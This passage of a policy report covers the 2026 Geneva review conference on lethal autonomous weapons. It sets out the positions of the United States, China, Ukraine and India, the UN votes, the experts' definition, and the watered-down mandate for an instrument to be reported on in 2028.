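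At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, American diplomats asked for a mandate of several years for further talks, with more sessions each year and subgroups for legal and technical questions. They also wanted states to tell each other voluntarily how they apply the law of war to autonomous weapons. The United States has published more about its own policy than the other three countries, so it would give up less in such an exchange.

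### China: a ban with five conditions

China said in 2018 that it would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW experts, it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate.

The paper lists five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon:

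1. It is lethal, with a large enough explosive charge or other means of killing.
2. It is autonomous, with no human intervention or control during the whole task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions and targets.
5. It evolves, learning from its surroundings and extending its abilities beyond what people expected.

The list makes sense only if a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable. If one were enough, every rifle would be unacceptable, because a rifle is lethal. But hardly any weapon has all five.

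| Characteristic | Anti-personnel mine | Harpy | Ukraine's quadcopters in the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No human control during the task | Yes, once laid | Yes, once launched | Yes, by the maker's account |
| Cannot be stopped | Yes, in practice | Probably, in the original version | Apparently, since they had no link |
| Kills indiscriminately | Yes | No, it looks for radars | No, they looked for soldiers and vehicles |
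| Learns beyond expectations | No | No | No sign of it |
| Unacceptable under China's list? | No | No | No |

The ban would not cover even a landmine, the standard example of an indiscriminate weapon, because a landmine cannot learn. The fourth condition also makes most of the ban redundant, since the law of war already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. And an army would have little use for a weapon that it couldn't stop and that kept changing in unexpected ways.

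Weapons in the second category, the acceptable ones, may be highly autonomous, but people must keep them under control and be able to suspend them at any time. A munition like the original Harpy seems to fit neither category, because it isn't indiscriminate enough to be banned and probably can't be called back. The paper does not explain what should happen to such weapons, which include many of those that armies want.

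The five conditions let China support a ban in public without giving up anything it is known to be building. Chinese diplomats have also avoided committing to a treaty text. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, they gave one of the shortest statements, asking only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" reached by consensus.

### Ukraine: caution, then openness

Ukraine has reason to be careful about a protocol, which would bind it if it joined but would not bind Russia unless Russia joined too. In 2025 Ukraine moved to leave the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, after following a ban that Russia had never accepted. It would not want to be in the same position with drones, because its defence depends on them far more than on mines.

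By November 2026, Ukraine seemed readier to consider new rules. The Guardian listed it among the European and NATO countries that had expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to consider one, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The Guardian also listed China and Iran as having expressed support or willingness.

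"Support or willingness" covers a wide range of views. A government can back negotiations because it expects to influence the text, or because it wants Russia to take the blame for refusing, and still not join the protocol. Ukraine's openness is therefore weak evidence that it would accept limits on its own drones during the war.

### India: keep talking, and only in the CCW

India wants the experts to keep deliberating, with no deadline for starting work on a treaty. At the September meeting, its ambassador asked for a mandate with "sufficient time" and for room to compare how states were applying the principles they had already agreed. The ambassador warned against stigmatising new technology and rules that would hinder legitimate research.

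India also wants the talks to stay in the CCW. It argues that the CCW includes the major military powers and that a second set of talks would produce competing rules. The argument has some merit, since India would gain little from a treaty that China ignored. The CCW also gives India a veto, which it would not have in talks that decide by majority.

The ambassador said that states "inhabit different security realities". India has two nuclear-armed neighbours, and one of them, Pakistan, disagrees with it about the treaty. Pakistan, which India attacked with loitering munitions in 2025, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In November it told the conference that the convention's credibility depended on the decision on a mandate.

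### How they voted in New York

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so its votes show where individual governments stand. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023. The last row below is a vote in the Assembly's disarmament committee, which includes all member states.

| Vote | Result (for–against–abstaining) | United States | China | Ukraine | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
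| December 2023 | 152–4–11 | For | Abstained | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166–3–15 | For | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained |
| December 2025 | 164–6–7 | Against | Abstained | Not against | Not against |
| October 2026 (committee) | 163–5–9 | Against | Abstained | Not against | Not against |

"Not against" means only that the country was not among the few that voted no.

The text of the resolution changed each year. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and the 2024 one set up the consultations in New York at which Guterres spoke in May 2025. The 2025 resolution looked ahead to negotiations, and the 2026 one called on the CCW's parties to begin them. The United States may therefore have switched from yes to no partly because the texts became stronger. But the switch also came after President Trump returned to office, and in October 2026 the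 United States voted no alongside Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus.

China's abstentions are more consistent. They fit a government that wants to be seen supporting rules without being pressed to write them.

### The experts' text

In 2023 the CCW's parties gave their expert group the modest task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). The elements were meant for a future agreement, binding or not. The group met for 30 days over three years under Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, who kept revising a single draft that delegates called the rolling text.

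By the end of 2025, delegations had provisionally agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes it as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This is close to the Red Cross definition. The final version, which the group adopted on 4 September 2026, adds that the system must be capable of causing death and excludes any attack in which the person planning or carrying it out decides both the specific target and the timing.

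Because of this exclusion, the definition does not cover a drone sent straight at one marked truck on the wooded road described earlier, but it does cover a loitering munition that has forty minutes to attack any military truck there. Russia could argue that the definition leaves out the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia, since its operators apparently chose both the petrol station and the time of launch.

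**What it would prohibit.** Many delegations wanted to ban some weapons and restrict the rest. France and Spain said the adopted text keeps this two-tier structure, but it contains little that is new. The ICRC concluded that the experts had failed to agree on what to prohibit or restrict and had only reaffirmed general principles of the law of war. Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature remain illegal. The text omits both bans that the ICRC wants, on weapons that target people and on weapons whose effects users cannot predict.

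Under the text's proposed restrictions, states should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command. They should set appropriate limits on target types and on the duration, area and scale of operations, and ensure, as far as feasible, that the weapons can be stopped or disabled. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. The text states that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

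These measures would help if armies took them seriously, but the words "appropriate" and "feasible" let each government set its own limits, much as the Pentagon's directive lets American commanders set theirs.

The experts agreed that complying with the law of war requires control and human judgement. According to Italy's delegate, people can exercise these "directly or indirectly". An officer who approves an area, a time and a type of target before launch could claim to exercise indirect control, so the experts' text would not require a person to approve each attack.

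The word order may also matter. After the text was adopted, In den Bosch and the American, Brazilian and Singaporean delegates all spoke of "control and human judgment", while many earlier discussions used "human judgement and control". The newer phrase makes it less clear that the control must be human. The change could be an accident of drafting, but diplomats had spent days on these paragraphs.

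### What disappeared in the last week

The experts met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. On 3 September, in den Bosch presented a new draft and explained his changes, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

He had deleted one much-disputed paragraph. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" would have made existing legal duties look optional, so he left the matter to future negotiations. Austria regretted the deletion and said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

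Most delegates who spoke that day said they could accept the draft. Switzerland called it the minimum needed to move forward, and Brazil warned that weakening it further would be untenable. Armenia was pleased that the draft still had safeguards on reliability.

The text got weaker anyway. A week later, Brazil said that it no longer mentioned reliability, predictability and traceability, which every earlier version had included. Predictability means that a commander can tell in advance roughly what a weapon will do, and traceability means that investigators can find out afterwards why it did it. Cuba and Panama also regretted the loss of references to ethics. Austria complained that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes "at last minute". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, blamed the United States and Russia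 for gradually weakening the text.

Weapons reviews were another weak point. In its January *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch had objected to a phrase that listed these reviews alongside states' legal obligations, as if they were separate. Additional Protocol I requires China and Ukraine to conduct the reviews, but not the United States or India, which helps explain why the experts struggled to agree on common wording. They also ran out of time to agree on when a state should review a weapon again after changing its software.

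Even so, the group had produced a definition after more than a decade without one. In den Bosch called the result "monumental". That overstates it, but many of the delegates who criticised the gaps also wanted to use the text as a basis for negotiations.

### Four proposals for a mandate

The review conference had to decide what the experts should do next. Support for their work had been growing. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the draft text. On 22 October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland and including France, Germany and Brazil asked for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Three weeks later, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed a similar plan in a formal paper. They argued that states should settle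 the remaining disputes during negotiations rather than discuss them all again.

| Proposal | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria and six others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
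| Adopted | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

By the middle of the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) put the number at around 100 and named the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

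It is less certain how firm the 100 were. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, The Guardian reported that France and Germany were among the countries that resisted a binding law and preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet both had joined the Irish-led call a month earlier. They may have wanted negotiations to begin while keeping the outcome open. France had said at the September meeting that it could accept a negotiating mandate but would work for one acceptable to everybody.

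### How Russia held up the conference

Russia objected to the agenda on Monday, the first day, and to the rules of procedure. The dispute forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings, and much of the bargaining took place in private. The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and it failed to carry out its usual review of how the convention was working.

Russia's stated view of the weapons is much like the American one. Its delegate had said in September that existing law applied fully, that there were no convincing reasons for new bans and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. But diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering in Geneva, while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept.

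Løvold, who followed the talks closely, described how the proposal became weaker. On Thursday evening it still contained a plan to negotiate a protocol, but with bracketed alternatives beside every important word. On Friday afternoon a new draft offered a "framework protocol", a term nobody in the room could fully explain. Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts.

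At about two in the morning, the draft on the screen would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegates reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and said they had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. Both phrases had been removed by half past three.

Løvold holds Russia and the United States jointly responsible. He is not neutral, since he writes for a publication of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but his account fits those of the news agencies. Russia did more to block the wording during the final night. The United States had already done much to make a binding mandate unlikely, and it is unclear whether it would have accepted one if Russia had given way.

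On the last day, delegates from Egypt, which is outside the convention, shouted at the chair because several non-member states had been excluded from the negotiations.

### The mandate of 21 November

The conference ended before dawn on Saturday. Its central decision was that the experts will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, the final document again leaves open what kind of instrument this will be.

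The experts are to explain how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons and what would help states follow it. They must also consider whether that law needs to be codified or developed further. In 2028 they will report to the convention's parties and recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol. They first meet from 1 to 5 March 2027 and again from 30 August to 3 September.

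This is some progress, because the new mandate covers the instrument itself, not only its elements as the old one did. The parties also formally endorsed the September text, so nobody should have to reopen the definition.

But the experts can adopt their report only by consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other party can block a recommendation for a protocol in 2028, as Russia blocked the word "negotiate" in 2026. The experts have 20 meeting days over two years, fewer than the 25 that the seven countries wanted in 2027 alone. The three years of work on the elements took 30 meeting days.

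Even a finished protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it. The ban on blinding lasers is more than 30 years old, and 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined it by May 2026. A state that disliked a protocol on autonomous weapons could let the others adopt it and then stay out. Singapore's delegate seemed to expect this, telling the September meeting that a binding treaty without the states that have these weapons would hardly be effective.

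### "Half full or half empty"

The conference's chair, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the deal a significant achievement that showed diplomacy "can still deliver concrete results" in a deeply divided world. He told AFP that the next stage should establish which weapons the law of war can forbid and which it can regulate (AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026)). That is hopeful, since negotiators had removed "prohibitions and restrictions" from the mandate a few hours before. But the mandate does not stop the experts from discussing either, and they can start from the September text.

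Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also spoke of an achievement, but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026, but will leave office at the end of the year without one.

Campaigners were mostly disappointed. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and its director, Nicole van Rooijen, said the delay put civilians at risk while armies were already using the technology. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, complained that states had agreed to talk for a fourteenth year. The ICRC called the result a missed opportunity, but thought the large majority in favour of negotiations sent a strong signal.

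The campaigners are right that the mandate contains no commitment to a treaty. They also have a fair complaint about delay, because two years is a long time in drone software development. But a tougher text may not have been achievable in Geneva that week. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse". If Russia had refused everything, the expert group could have ended with no mandate.

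### Trump and Xi

The United States said that Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had also discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons in their meetings the same week as the Geneva talks, the Guardian reported.

The American account contains nothing more than that, which falls short of an agreement. Both governments had already endorsed human control, but in terms loose enough to mean very different things. The American delegation in Geneva remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Still, the subject had reached the highest level of government in the two countries with the largest military budgets. In 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. A comparable sentence on conventional weapons would be harder to write but more relevant to current wars.

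### Could states go elsewhere?

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW. Governments frustrated with the CCW's weak rules on landmines did this in the 1990s, negotiating their own ban in just over a year, and others did the same for cluster munitions in 2007 and 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, said that states can negotiate such treaties within 15 months.

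The General Assembly could also, in principle, start negotiations on autonomous weapons by vote. In 2013 it voted to adopt a treaty on the arms trade, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the same text at a conference that worked by consensus. The 163 votes for a resolution in October 2026 suggest that a majority would exist, but that resolution asked the CCW to act, and some of the states that voted for it might not support bypassing the CCW.

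South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned in September against moving the talks. Russia and India, which are less interested in a treaty, gave similar warnings. Panama suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference to consider a new protocol. The conference would probably still need consensus to adopt a protocol.

The main weakness of an outside treaty is that the four countries would probably not join it. None of them has joined the ban on cluster munitions, and the United States, China and India never joined the landmine ban. A treaty could still affect them if it made the weapons harder to sell or to buy parts for, or if their allies refused to operate alongside them. Ukraine would feel that pressure most because it depends on European money and equipment.

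States have also tried voluntary commitments on military AI more broadly. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a set of principles at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Neither the United States nor China signed at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026.

The UN held its first meeting on military AI in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It covered decision-support systems such as Maven, which the CCW talks largely leave aside because these systems are not weapons. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) reports that many participants worried that faster targeting leaves less time for human judgement. Their suggestions ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information. Russia rejected anything binding, and the United States, which had used Maven against Iran that spring, did not attend. The participants agreed that they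 should meet again, but on little else.
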